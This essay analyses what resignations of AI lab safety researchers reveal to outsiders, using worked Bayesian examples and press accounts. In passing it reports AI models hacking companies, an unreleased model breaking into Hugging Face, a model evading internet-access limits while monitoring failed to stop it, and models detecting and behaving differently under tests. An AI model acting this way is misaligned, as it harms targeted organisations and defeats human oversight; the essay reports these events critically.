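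Dated messages would help test this explanation. They might show that he decided to resign soon after a particular event, such as one of the summer's incidents in which AI models hacked real companies, and left as soon as he could. A plan made in the spring to resign in September would count against urgency. The Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before his first post, according to paddo, so he had planned the announcement to some extent, but an exclusive takes days to arrange, not months.

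Another possibility is that he wanted people to see that he had nothing to gain. He told Axios that he could no longer profit from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", and he could say so because he had left before the cliff. Someone who gave up shares mainly for this purpose would probably announce it at once, and perhaps promise to give away any shares in other labs. Coxon's forfeit became news only the next day, and he kept his OpenAI equity. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suspects that Coxon told AI safety advocacy groups about his plan beforehand and asked them to spread the post. If so, his messages with those groups might show whether they discussed the vesting date.

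Or money may not matter much to him. The best evidence of that would be earlier choices such as making large donations, living frugally or turning down better-paid work. It would also help to know how much unvested OpenAI equity he gave up when he moved to Anthropic, and whether Anthropic compensated him for it.

Each explanation is compatible with sincerity, and all of them could be true at once, but they affect how much an outsider can learn from the forfeit. If money means little to Coxon, the prospect of losing it would not have kept him in the job even if he had been content there, as it would most employees, so the likelihood ratio is lower than the dollar figure suggests. If he wanted to look disinterested, the forfeit shows how badly he wanted to persuade people, but a person seeking fame might want that just as badly. The timing is most informative if he left out of urgency, because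 few people would give up hundreds of thousands of dollars to avoid a two-month delay unless they thought the delay mattered.

A vesting cliff also limits what outsiders can learn from resignations, because the employees who lose their whole grant are the newest and have seen the least of the company. Coxon gave up all his Anthropic equity after four months there. He had worked at OpenAI for more than two years and knew it much better, but he still had equity in that company.

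### The OpenAI shares

Coxon's OpenAI equity made his loss from leaving Anthropic easier to bear, but did not reduce it. His sacrifice is the difference between what he would have had by staying and what he had after leaving, and he would have owned the OpenAI shares either way.

Suppose he had $300,000 in savings and $3 million of OpenAI shares as well as the $4.8 million grant. If he had stayed until the grant vested, he would have had $8.1 million, ignoring salary and changes in share prices. Leaving would reduce that to $3.3 million, or by about 1.3 halvings. Without the OpenAI shares, leaving would reduce his wealth from $5.1 million to $300,000, or by about 4.1 halvings. The same $4.8 million loss is far more severe in the second case.

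The OpenAI shares also gave him a financial interest in that company. OpenAI was preparing its own listing, with a reported target of more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan. If investors pay more for AI companies when they hear that the technology is powerful enough to be dangerous, Coxon stood to gain from his warning. But he had accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and raised the idea of a ban that would probably lower its share price. His shares probably gave him more reason to stay quiet than to speak.

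### A belief about AI or about Anthropic

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was afraid of what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also said that models were becoming harder to monitor, and that working with models that detect when they are being tested was now routine. This difficulty, combined with the pressure to win, made him quit.

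These fears apply to every frontier lab, so Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he believes the technology and the race are dangerous, but poor evidence that Anthropic has an internal problem.

Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, which is slight evidence that it hadn't. A confidentiality agreement might have stopped him from describing a skipped test, but it would not have forced him to say this, and he could have declined to answer. He was also trying to alarm people, so an example would have helped his case. Saunders's silence about OpenAI in early May 2024 was less informative, because readers could not tell what he was leaving out.

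How much his answer to Axios should reassure an outsider depends on what he could have seen. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that Anthropic had secretly compromised safety to keep up with its rivals. A pretraining researcher with four months at the company might have had a 30% chance of finding out. Assuming he would have told Axios whatever he had found, the probability of his answer is 70% if the company had compromised safety and 100% if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 0.7, which lowers the outsider's estimate from 20% to about 15%. The same answer from someone who had run safety testing for years and had a 90% chance of finding out would lower it to about 2%.

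Coxon's answer was also narrow. It concerned safety compromised for the sake of competition, not accidents or policy changes. The public already knew that Anthropic had had both. Nolan reports that its models, like OpenAI's, had taken unauthorised actions in the real world during testing. According to The Next Web, in February 2026 the company abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of its models. An outsider can learn more about Anthropic's conduct from these events than from Coxon's resignation. He says he joined after the policy had changed, so that change alone is unlikely to have made him leave.

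He came closer to criticising the labs' conduct when he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose measured words for the press but express fear in private. He was well placed to make this complaint about candour. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, supported him in part, writing in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were, the more concerned they were. But fear of extinction extends beyond Anthropic and the other leading labs. Nolan points to a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe.

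Dario Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo. A chief executive could hardly have said that about an accusation that his company had skipped a safety test. The two disagreed about what to do. Amodei had just published an essay proposing to pace AI development without halting model training, while Coxon thought a temporary ban might be necessary.

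### The objection that he exposed no wrongdoing

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline. Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, as Forlini reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026). Krietzberg objected that Coxon had revealed no private information about the labs' practices and alleged no specific wrongdoing. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and argued that people could not correct negligence without knowing where it had happened. She expected the fear he had spread to produce terrible policy. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or an example of leaders disregarding a warning.

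Krietzberg was right about what the posts contained, and Coxon's remarks to Axios support his account. An outsider who had taken the resignation as a sign of misconduct at Anthropic should accept the correction. But someone who knows a lab's plans can have good reason for alarm even if the lab has done nothing wrong. For example, suppose an engineer thinks the rock under a dam her employer is about to build will not hold. The company has its permits and has passed every inspection, so she has no wrongdoing to report, but the people downstream would still want to hear from her.

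Researchers at an AI lab may know how soon it intends to hand its research over to AI models, how powerful the next model is meant to be, and whether anyone has a method for controlling it. Coxon asked his fellow researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He thought the labs' existing safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though The Next Web points out that he did not call it fake.

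This reply shows how Coxon's alarm could be justified, but an outsider still has to decide whether it is. If his forecast rests on plans the public has not seen, other people can learn something from it even though he cannot disclose them. If it rests on published research and the news, his opinion deserves about the same weight as any other well-informed researcher's. His admission that he had no secrets to reveal suggests the latter, at least for his claims about what the industry's leaders believe. Many colleagues who knew as much as he did chose to stay, though most had more money at stake. He could make his forecast easier to judge by publishing dated predictions that reveal nothing confidential, such as how much of a lab's research AI models will be doing unaided by the middle of 2027.

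### The objection that he exaggerated

On the night of the resignation, Marcus wrote that he disagreed with Coxon about timing and that Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon. But he found the first-hand account of how people at the two labs think plausible and disconcerting (Marcus 2026, *Two dire warnings*).

In his longer reply two days later, Marcus argued that three years in the labs had made Coxon a good witness to his colleagues' beliefs, but not an expert on how AI might wipe out humanity. That question depends on matters outside machine learning, including how wars are fought. Marcus does not think that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon. Even if they were hostile and superintelligent, he argued, somebody would still have to explain how they could kill everyone. He said Coxon had not tried to, and Coxon's forfeited equity does not supply that explanation.

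Lambert thinks Coxon is sincere but gives another reason to doubt his forecast. In Lambert's experience, people at the leading labs, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. If he is right, the atmosphere that leads researchers to overestimate the danger also makes them more willing to give up money because of it, so an outsider cannot use the sacrifice to rule out this error. Lambert also expects AI's help with AI research to bring smaller gains than insiders predict, because people will still be a bottleneck in building models and deciding how a lab uses its resources.

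But Lambert concedes that many of these researchers bet on AI early, have been right repeatedly, and have forecast its abilities better than he did. Their record is a good reason to take seriously insiders' forecasts of what models will be able to do. It supports a forecast of extinction much less, because extinction also depends on what the models would try to do and whether people could stop them.

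### The charge of marketing

Some critics regard warnings like Coxon's as advertising, since a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful. Huamani (2026) notes that Anthropic has also long pitched itself as more responsible than its rivals, and fear of AI could make that pitch more attractive. When Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon while still leading alignment science at Anthropic, many people saw either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing" weeks before the company's listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Josh Marshall observed in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* that left-leaning critics were reflexively dismissing the warnings as an attempt to scare people. He thought they might be right but that the response came too easily.

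Coxon anticipated the charge, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in a post reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026). An outsider can't treat that denial as evidence, because a marketer would have written it too.

The forfeited equity is a much better answer. If his posts had raised Anthropic's value by 1%, the $4.8 million grant in the earlier example would have earned him $48,000, but he had given it up. If they had also raised OpenAI's value by 1%, his $3 million of shares there would have earned him $30,000. Nobody who was after money would give up $4.8 million to make $30,000. Forlini likewise thought that forfeiting the equity protected Coxon from the criticism that he stood to make millions from Anthropic's listing while telling others not to.

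Fame is another possible motive, but when Coxon decided to resign, he had little reason to expect more than a few days of modest publicity. Leike's thread had drawn about 6 million views and Sharma's announcement about 1 million. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo. Lambert thinks that Coxon coordinated the media coverage, but also that nobody foresaw how far the post would spread.

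The size of the audience does not make the warning more credible either. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, whatever the evidence. Both true and false warnings can spread this way. Lichtenberg thinks the timing helped the warning spread, because many Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year.

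Marcus's version of the marketing charge does not depend on anyone's motives. He argues that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time they hear it. Coxon's posts could have had that effect even if he was sincere. He had given up his own share of any gain at Anthropic, but the colleagues who endorsed his warning while still holding equity had not, so his forfeiture is not evidence of their motives.

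## David Robinson: lost access and career risk

Less than four weeks after Coxon left Anthropic, David Robinson announced that he had resigned from OpenAI, and he said much more than Coxon about how his lab worked. He gave his reasons on 3 October 2026 in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company and led the safety team's work on transparency, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

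Robinson knew OpenAI's safety procedures well because he had written some of them. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he helped draft the Preparedness Framework, which sets out the severe risks OpenAI tests its models for and the safeguards it requires. In translated extracts in 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* ("OpenAI's 'veteran of twelve reigns' resigns in protest"), he says he led the drafting. He also oversaw the safety reports that OpenAI published with 12 frontier model launches to describe the models' risks.

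Press reports describe no large financial sacrifice. If Robinson's first grant vested evenly over four years, he kept 87.5% of it, though any later grants would have had less time to vest. He had been at OpenAI for about two and a half years when it held a staff share sale in October 2025, so he may have left with cash from selling shares.

Some readers held this against him. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* ("An OpenAI veteran's resignation letter reveals the truth Altman least wants to admit") (爱范儿, 2026) describes a proposal that everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. A commenter on Hacker News joked that Robinson had made enough money from AI and could now say what he liked. Someone else replied that in America people without money don't dare to tell the truth, and that needing money to speak doesn't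 make a statement false. Disclosure would help an outsider estimate how much Robinson lost overall by resigning, and so how sincere he was, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards work.

### The criticism of constant sprints

Robinson agreed with people who had left before him that AI companies are not careful enough, but he thought the deeper problem was Silicon Valley's culture, not particular rules. He argued that Silicon Valley succeeded through extreme confidence and lacks the humility that people need when they handle dangerous technology. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and that he and his colleagues rarely had time to consider major changes.

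Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its guardrails in response. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report.

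He gave an example from that summer. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without anyone at OpenAI knowing. OpenAI then tightened its security, but by its own account the controls failed again. A model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, though it was designed to. Someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours after the alarm, according to 新智元.

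There is a reasonable case for iterative deployment, since developers can't foresee everything that millions of users will do with a model, and they can learn from small failures before more capable models make failures more serious. Robinson accepted that the method had helped OpenAI grow. But it works only if the company can survive each mistake, and he doubted that it always would. He cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September. Christiano had warned of a real risk that rapid progress would soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Robinson argued that if one of the foundation's directors believes that, the company can't go on relying on trial and error.

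OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026).

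These improvements don't contradict Robinson, because he had complained that OpenAI strengthens its safeguards after they fail. OpenAI had also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week after the model failed the company's safety tests. This is a better answer to him, because a company that put every launch ahead of safety would have released the model. But it doesn't refute his account of how people at OpenAI work, since a team that is always in a hurry can still catch some failures.

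### Running a lab like a nuclear plant

Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely, preventing reactor meltdowns or helping a financial system grow without collapsing.

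Layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a lab has three safeguards against a model reaching the internet, and each fails to stop 1 attempt in 20. If the failures are independent, all three fail only once in 8,000 attempts. But if a single configuration mistake can switch off all three, and such a mistake is in place 1% of the time, an attempt succeeds about once in 100. The third safeguard then adds almost nothing, and the lab would do better to prevent the mistake. Anthropic had admitted that a wrong setting turned off some of its protections.

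The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Engineers understand how a reactor can overheat much better than anyone understands why a model might seek to escape its restrictions. A plant's design may also stay the same for decades, while a lab replaces its models every few months. And a model may recognise a safety test and behave better during it. Robinson partly allowed for this by also proposing that, before building much more capable systems, researchers develop a new science of alignment that can ensure a model makes safe choices when nobody is watching.

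Aviation is also an awkward example for a critic of trial and error, because airlines became safe partly by investigating crashes. But after each crash, other aircraft kept flying and other people could learn from it. Robinson's argument is strongest if AI could cause an accident nobody could recover from, and weaker for accidents like the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI survived and studied.

### Claims an outsider can check

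Coxon gave up all his Anthropic equity but told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety. Robinson may have given up much less, but an outsider can learn more from him about the lab he left, because he described its working methods and was in a position to observe them. Several of his claims can also be checked.

| Robinson's claim | What an outsider can check | What only OpenAI's records could settle |
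|---|---|---|
| Safeguards failed again after the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI's own report of the failure | Why the automatic shutdown did not work |
| He met no colleague with practical safety experience in aviation, nuclear power or finance | Work histories that staff have made public | Whether any such people had a say over launches |
| The company sprints from launch to launch | Release dates | How long safety reviews took, and whether managers cut any short |
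| The company takes too little care | Accidents that become public | Which warnings staff gave, and how managers responded |

A checkable claim is a better signal of accuracy than lost equity. Forfeiting shares costs a leaver the same amount whether the accusation is right or wrong. Publishing a checkable accusation carries little risk if it is right but can ruin the leaver's reputation if it is wrong, and Spence's model depends on this kind of difference in risk. A leaver who knows that former colleagues will read every line has good reason to be careful about checkable details.

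Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that OpenAI rushes its safety reviews. If it does, the person who oversees its safety reports might have a 10% chance of resigning and publishing an essay like Robinson's. If it doesn't, the chance might be 2%. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the outsider's credence should rise to about 68%. If a different researcher gave up $5 million because they believed nobody should build superintelligence, the outsider's credence should stay at about 30%.

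But the claim that is easiest to confirm adds the least, because OpenAI had already disclosed the second failure of its controls. Robinson added the explanation that the failures come from a culture in which people have no time to think, which is much harder to test. The release dates do show a fast pace. Twelve launches in three and a half years is an average of one every three and a half months, and they came closer together than that if he took over the reports some time after joining. Whether the pace is too fast for good safety work depends on how many people did the work and what they skipped.

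His claim about colleagues is new, and OpenAI could easily answer it by naming employees who have run safety programmes in other industries. In its reported replies to Reuters and Bloomberg, the company named nobody. That is only slight evidence in his favour, because companies often decline to argue with former staff point by point. He also spoke only of people he had met, so he could be right even if a few specialists work elsewhere in OpenAI.

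Robinson's criticism reflects on his own work, because he helped write the framework and oversaw the reports. This makes it more credible, since people don't usually volunteer that their own department took too little care. But blaming the culture may have let him spread responsibility for failures that happened while he was there. The criticisms that Reuters and 爱范儿 describe don't include an allegation that any of the 12 safety reports contained a false statement. A false statement he knew about would be a more serious internal problem than haste, and easier to investigate.

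A week later, he told NPR again that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). An outsider shouldn't count the interview as a second piece of evidence, since he made both statements. An account from one of the engineers who responded to the alarm would add much more.

### Losing access

Robinson lost the chance to shape OpenAI's next safety report when he left. He was still recruiting an editor for safety transparency on 10 September, according to 新智元. He may not have decided to resign by then, or he may have wanted to leave his team properly staffed.

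On 5 October 2026 New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Several described losses other than money. One compared leaving a lab to giving up citizenship, according to 不懂经. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that he was nothing now and asking who would protect him. Coxon said staying at a lab was a way of coping with powerlessness, because an employee could at least watch the next model being trained and feel involved.

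Some of the loss is social. Coxon described Anthropic's staff, who call themselves "ants", as people who write long arguments to one another and readily switch to duller, lower-status jobs for the mission. Someone who leaves such a close group may lose daily contact with most of their friends as well as a job. But disagreement didn't always mean hostility. Coxon found it possible to tell colleagues politely that they were about to destroy the world and then end the video call.

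Losing access hurts some people more than others, depending on their work. A researcher who studies unreleased models can't do the same job elsewhere. An outside researcher can experiment on models anyone can download, but may lack the computing power to repeat a large lab's experiments. An economist may lose less, and at least one of the eight people in the magazine thought research on unemployment and social change would go better outside a company.

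How much someone gives up by resigning also depends on how much influence they thought they had. According to 新智元, Robinson concluded that pressure for safety had to come from outside the companies. If he believed that, he thought he was giving up little influence by leaving, so an outsider can't use his seniority to measure his sacrifice. But his low opinion of his influence is also informative, because he had spent years trying to use it.

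Access also makes a former employee worth listening to, but what they learned becomes less useful over time. At the rate of Robinson's 12 launches, OpenAI releases three or four frontier models in the year after someone leaves. By then, a former employee's account of how the company tests its models may describe tests it has replaced. Knowledge of a company's plans also goes out of date. 不懂经 reports that a conversation with Anthropic's research leadership about the company's next year settled Coxon's decision to resign, and that some of the people involved no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time. The year they discussed will be over by late 2027.

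Facts about particular systems probably go out of date faster than facts about habits. Saunders had been gone for seven months when he testified in September 2024 about weak access controls, and OpenAI could have fixed them in a week. A culture of rushing is harder to change, so Robinson's description may stay accurate for longer. Leavers can also follow some developments through friends and public announcements. Four months after he resigned, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that departures had decimated OpenAI's AGI safety researchers, and the magazine named eight people who had left besides Sutskever and Leike. He could learn about departures without access to OpenAI's computers, but he couldn't learn how its newest model behaved in the same way.

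### What happens to people who report wrongdoing

A leaver who criticises a former employer may also have trouble finding the next job. There are too few cases at AI labs to estimate the risk directly, so the best figures come from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers a random sample of 30 people from public lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. Beri or a colleague spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to record 58 details such as the person's job, motives and treatment.

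Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered damage to their careers. Beri and Baker give ranges because some cases were unclear. For career damage, the lower figure includes only the clear cases, 13 people out of 30, and the upper figure of 17 also includes all the unclear ones. Four people received death threats.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only successful reports, and mostly famous ones. It leaves out people whose warnings everyone ignored, who may have suffered without achieving anything. Fame could distort the figures in either direction. Newspapers are more likely to cover someone whose employer retaliated, but an employer may be more cautious with someone newspapers are watching.

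*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), an older study by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, found worse outcomes. It examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had exposed each one. Of the named employees who exposed a fraud, 82% reportedly lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or saw their duties change significantly.

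AI researchers who resign before speaking should fare better than this. By the time Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI could no longer dismiss him or change his duties. Researchers with rare skills can also choose among rival labs, universities and nonprofits, and many have savings that an accountant who exposes a fraud would lack. Some potential employers in AI safety may count public criticism of a lab in a candidate's favour. Most people who resign accuse their labs of poor judgement, which executives have less reason to fear than an accusation of crime. Public acclaim can offset some of the remaining harm. Matias (2026) praised Robinson as one of the wisest and most principled people he knew, and Huamani reports that Senator Bernie Sanders publicly agreed with Coxon.

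These advantages don't protect everyone. A specialist in safety reports has fewer potential employers than someone who can train a frontier model, and an employee who speaks out before leaving can still lose the job. The day before Robinson's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company said it had parted with them for mishandling sensitive information, according to 爱范儿. Joshua Achiam, who had left in July as OpenAI's chief futurist, replied that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets. But he said OpenAI needed to explain what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. Without that explanation, an outsider can't tell whether the company was punishing critics or enforcing an ordinary rule. TechCrunch reported no connection between these departures and Robinson's resignation,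 according to Bot Mutiny.

### Careers after leaving

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, resigned in 2024. The Obsolete Newsletter reported that OpenAI also disbanded its AGI readiness team. Brundage later founded AVERI, an independent institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies. According to 不懂经, he wants auditors to examine the companies' procedures, evaluations and safeguards so that the companies no longer assess themselves.

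Auditing could restore some of the access that an employee loses by resigning. An auditor with the right to see OpenAI's records could find out how long its safety reviews took and check again after the next launch, when Robinson's knowledge would be out of date. But an auditor needs the company's consent unless the law requires the audit. Brundage also has a professional interest in persuading the public that the labs need outside scrutiny, just as Leike had an interest in Anthropic's success.

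Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (2025), is a detailed scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. Forecasting suits someone without access to a lab, because much of the evidence is public and anyone can compare the forecasts with what happens.

Brundage and Kokotajlo are a poor guide to the average leaver's prospects, because people who start organisations attract attention. A researcher who resigned, criticised a lab and then failed to find work would be much less likely to appear in a magazine. Estimating the risk properly would require following everyone who left the labs in a given year, including those who said nothing, and comparing their jobs a few years later.

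## How far the cost should raise an outsider's credence

The people in these cases gave up very different things, and some kept more than the headlines implied.

| Who left | Gave up or put at risk | Kept | What came next | What they alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, OpenAI, February 2024 | At first, his freedom to criticise; from June, some of his vested equity | Vested equity, though he feared he might never be able to sell it | Interviews and Senate testimony | Weak security; deployment put ahead of testing |
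| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | About $2 million of vested equity, at least 85% of his family's wealth | The equity, in the end, and his freedom to criticise | Founded a forecasting nonprofit | OpenAI would not behave responsibly around the time of AGI |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | An executive post and any unvested equity; put vested equity at risk by speaking | Work in the same field | Anthropic | Products put ahead of safety; too little compute for his team |
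| OpenAI researchers hired by Meta, 2025 | Unvested equity, which Meta reportedly offered to replace | Vested equity | Meta, for much higher pay | Nothing about safety |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Unvested equity, amount unknown | Vested equity | Plans to write and perhaps study poetry | Pressure to set aside what matters most, with no example |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Unvested equity, amount unknown | Vested equity | Harvard fellowship | Advertising would lead OpenAI to break its own rules |
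| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | All his Anthropic equity | OpenAI equity | Left the industry | Both labs were racing to superintelligence |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Influence over safety reports; unvested equity, amount unknown | Vested equity | Essay and interviews | Constant sprints; safeguards strengthened only after they fail |

Kokotajlo is the only one of these people whose financial stake has a published estimate. Their losses and complaints both vary. Steven Adler, a safety lead who left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years, complained mainly about the race, as Coxon did later. According to Fortune (2025), he called the race "a very risky gamble" and said no lab had a solution to alignment.

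A worked example can show how much the cost of resigning should raise an outsider's credence. Nobody has measured the rates it uses, so all its numbers are assumptions.

### From an insider's belief to an outsider's credence

Suppose an outsider starts with a credence of 20% that a lab has an internal problem, such as skipping safety tests it had promised to run. If the problem exists, each insider has a 10% chance of coming to believe in it, because most employees never see the evidence. If it doesn't exist, the chance is 3%, because people misread events and pass on rumours. An insider's belief in the problem therefore has a likelihood ratio of 10 to 3, or about 3.3.

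The outsider can't observe the belief, only what the insider does. Three acts are worth comparing:

- Free public criticism. When accusing the lab costs nothing, 50% of believers do it, and so do 2% of other insiders, perhaps out of resentment or a wish for attention.
- A costly resignation. At a high price and with no better job waiting, 10% of believers resign over safety, along with 0.05% of other insiders, or one in 2,000.
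- A well-paid lateral move. A rival's offer attracts 30% of believers and 15% of other insiders.

If the problem exists, the share of insiders who criticise the lab is 10% × 50% + 90% × 2%, or 6.8%. If it doesn't, the share is 3% × 50% + 97% × 2%, or about 3.4%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.0, and by Bayes' rule the outsider's credence rises from 20% to 33%. The same steps give the other rows below. In the last row, a hypothetical flawless lie detector proves the insider is sincere.

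| What the outsider learns about one insider | Likelihood ratio | Credence that the insider believes in the problem | Credence that the problem exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4% | 20% |
| Well-paid lateral move | 1.07 | 8% | 21% |
| Free public criticism | 2.0 | 54% | 33% |
| Costly resignation | 3.0 | 90% | 43% |
| Perfect proof of sincerity | 3.3 | 100% | 45% |

Compared with criticism that costs the insider nothing, a costly resignation makes an outsider much more confident that the insider is sincere, but only somewhat more confident that the lab has a problem.

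A lateral move is almost no evidence about safety, because so many people change jobs for ordinary reasons. Lilian Weng stepped down as a co-founder of Thinking Machines in July 2026 and rejoined OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026). The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes engineers leaving Meta for Google, Anthropic and OpenAI after layoffs and forced reassignments. It also reports that Meta offered large equity grants to some senior engineers who had resigned. An outsider who knew only that these people changed employers would learn nothing about safety at the companies they left.

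Leike also criticised OpenAI, so the row for free criticism is a better starting point for his case. An outsider might then raise their credence because Leike put vested equity at risk, or lower it because he was about to join a competitor.

### Why the credence stops at 45%

Suppose 20 out of 100 labs have the problem, and each lab has 1,000 insiders. At those 20 labs, 10% of insiders, or 2,000 people, believe their lab has it. At the other 80, 3% of insiders, or 2,400 people, wrongly believe the same. Even if an outsider could identify every sincere believer, only 2,000 of the 4,400, or 45%, would be right.

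A higher cost of resigning screens out people who don't believe what they are saying, but not the 2,400 who are sincere and mistaken, because they are as willing to bear it as the 2,000 who are right. At the assumed rates, a costly resignation already raises the outsider's credence to 43%, so a cost a hundred times higher could add no more than about two percentage points.

That conclusion depends on treating belief as all or nothing. Some insiders have a mild suspicion and others are certain, and if resigning means giving up a great deal, the people who resign may be the ones who are certain. Whether this helps the outsider depends on what made them certain.

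Suppose strong convictions come mostly from strong evidence. At a lab with the problem, 4% of insiders are strongly convinced and 6% are mildly convinced. At a lab without it, the figures are 0.5% and 2.5%. If only strongly convinced people will accept the losses that come with resigning, a resignation has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the outsider's credence to 67%, well above the old ceiling.

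But if strong convictions come mostly from temperament, because some people are quicker to take alarm, then perhaps 2% of insiders are strongly convinced at a lab with the problem and 1% at a lab without it. The ratio for someone who makes a very large sacrifice is then only 2, and the credence is 33%, no higher than after criticism that requires no sacrifice. In this case a larger sacrifice makes the resignation less informative, because it screens out the calmer believers, who were more often right.

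A leaver's history can help an outsider judge whether the resignation was a response to something seen at the lab or came from beliefs the leaver already held. Leike joined OpenAI thinking it was the best place for his research, so his opinion of the company fell while he worked there. That suggests he was responding to something he saw, though it could also have been a personal disappointment. If a researcher had expected disaster long before taking the job, the resignation would more likely reflect those earlier beliefs.

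People who stand to lose a lot by resigning also have a reason to check their facts first. If checking halved the share of insiders with mistaken beliefs, from 3% to 1.5%, the ceiling would rise from 45% to 62%. Checking helps most with complaints that an employee can investigate. A researcher can look for a missing test report, but can't settle whether superintelligence would kill everyone by checking facts inside the lab.

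### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

| Assumption changed | After free criticism | After a costly resignation | After perfect proof of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 43% | 45% |
| Mistaken belief in a problem: 1% of insiders, not 3% | 41% | 64% | 71% |
| Mistaken belief in a problem: 6% of insiders, not 3% | 26% | 29% | 29% |
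| Believers who resign: 5%, not 10% | 33% | 41% | 45% |
| Other insiders who resign: 0.5%, not 0.05% | 33% | 32% | 45% |
| Starting credence: 10%, not 20% | 18% | 25% | 27% |
| Starting credence: 40%, not 20% | 57% | 67% | 69% |
| A well-placed insider: believes with probability 50% if the problem exists and 5% if not | 60% | 70% | 71% |

The outsider's final credence depends far more on how often insiders are mistaken than on how many believers resign. Halving the share of believers who resign lowers it by only two points, while doubling the rate of mistaken belief lowers it by 14. The starting credence also matters a great deal, and it depends on things like the lab's record of keeping promises, which an outsider can look into without waiting for a resignation.

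The well-placed insider in the last row might be someone who runs the safety tests. This person would probably know if the lab had skipped one, and would rarely think it had when it hadn't. Criticism that costs them nothing raises the outsider's credence to 60%, which is higher than it would be after criticism from an ordinary employee whose sincerity was perfectly proven.

Some people gave weight to Robinson's resignation for a similar reason. Matias wrote that when Robinson decides a problem is too endemic to solve from the inside, it is time to notice and take action. This relies on Robinson's judgement rather than his sacrifice. Matias admires Robinson, but the reasoning is sound if the admiration is deserved. Talking Points Memo asked in a headline whether Robinson was "our reliable narrator", which is also a better question than how many shares he gave up.

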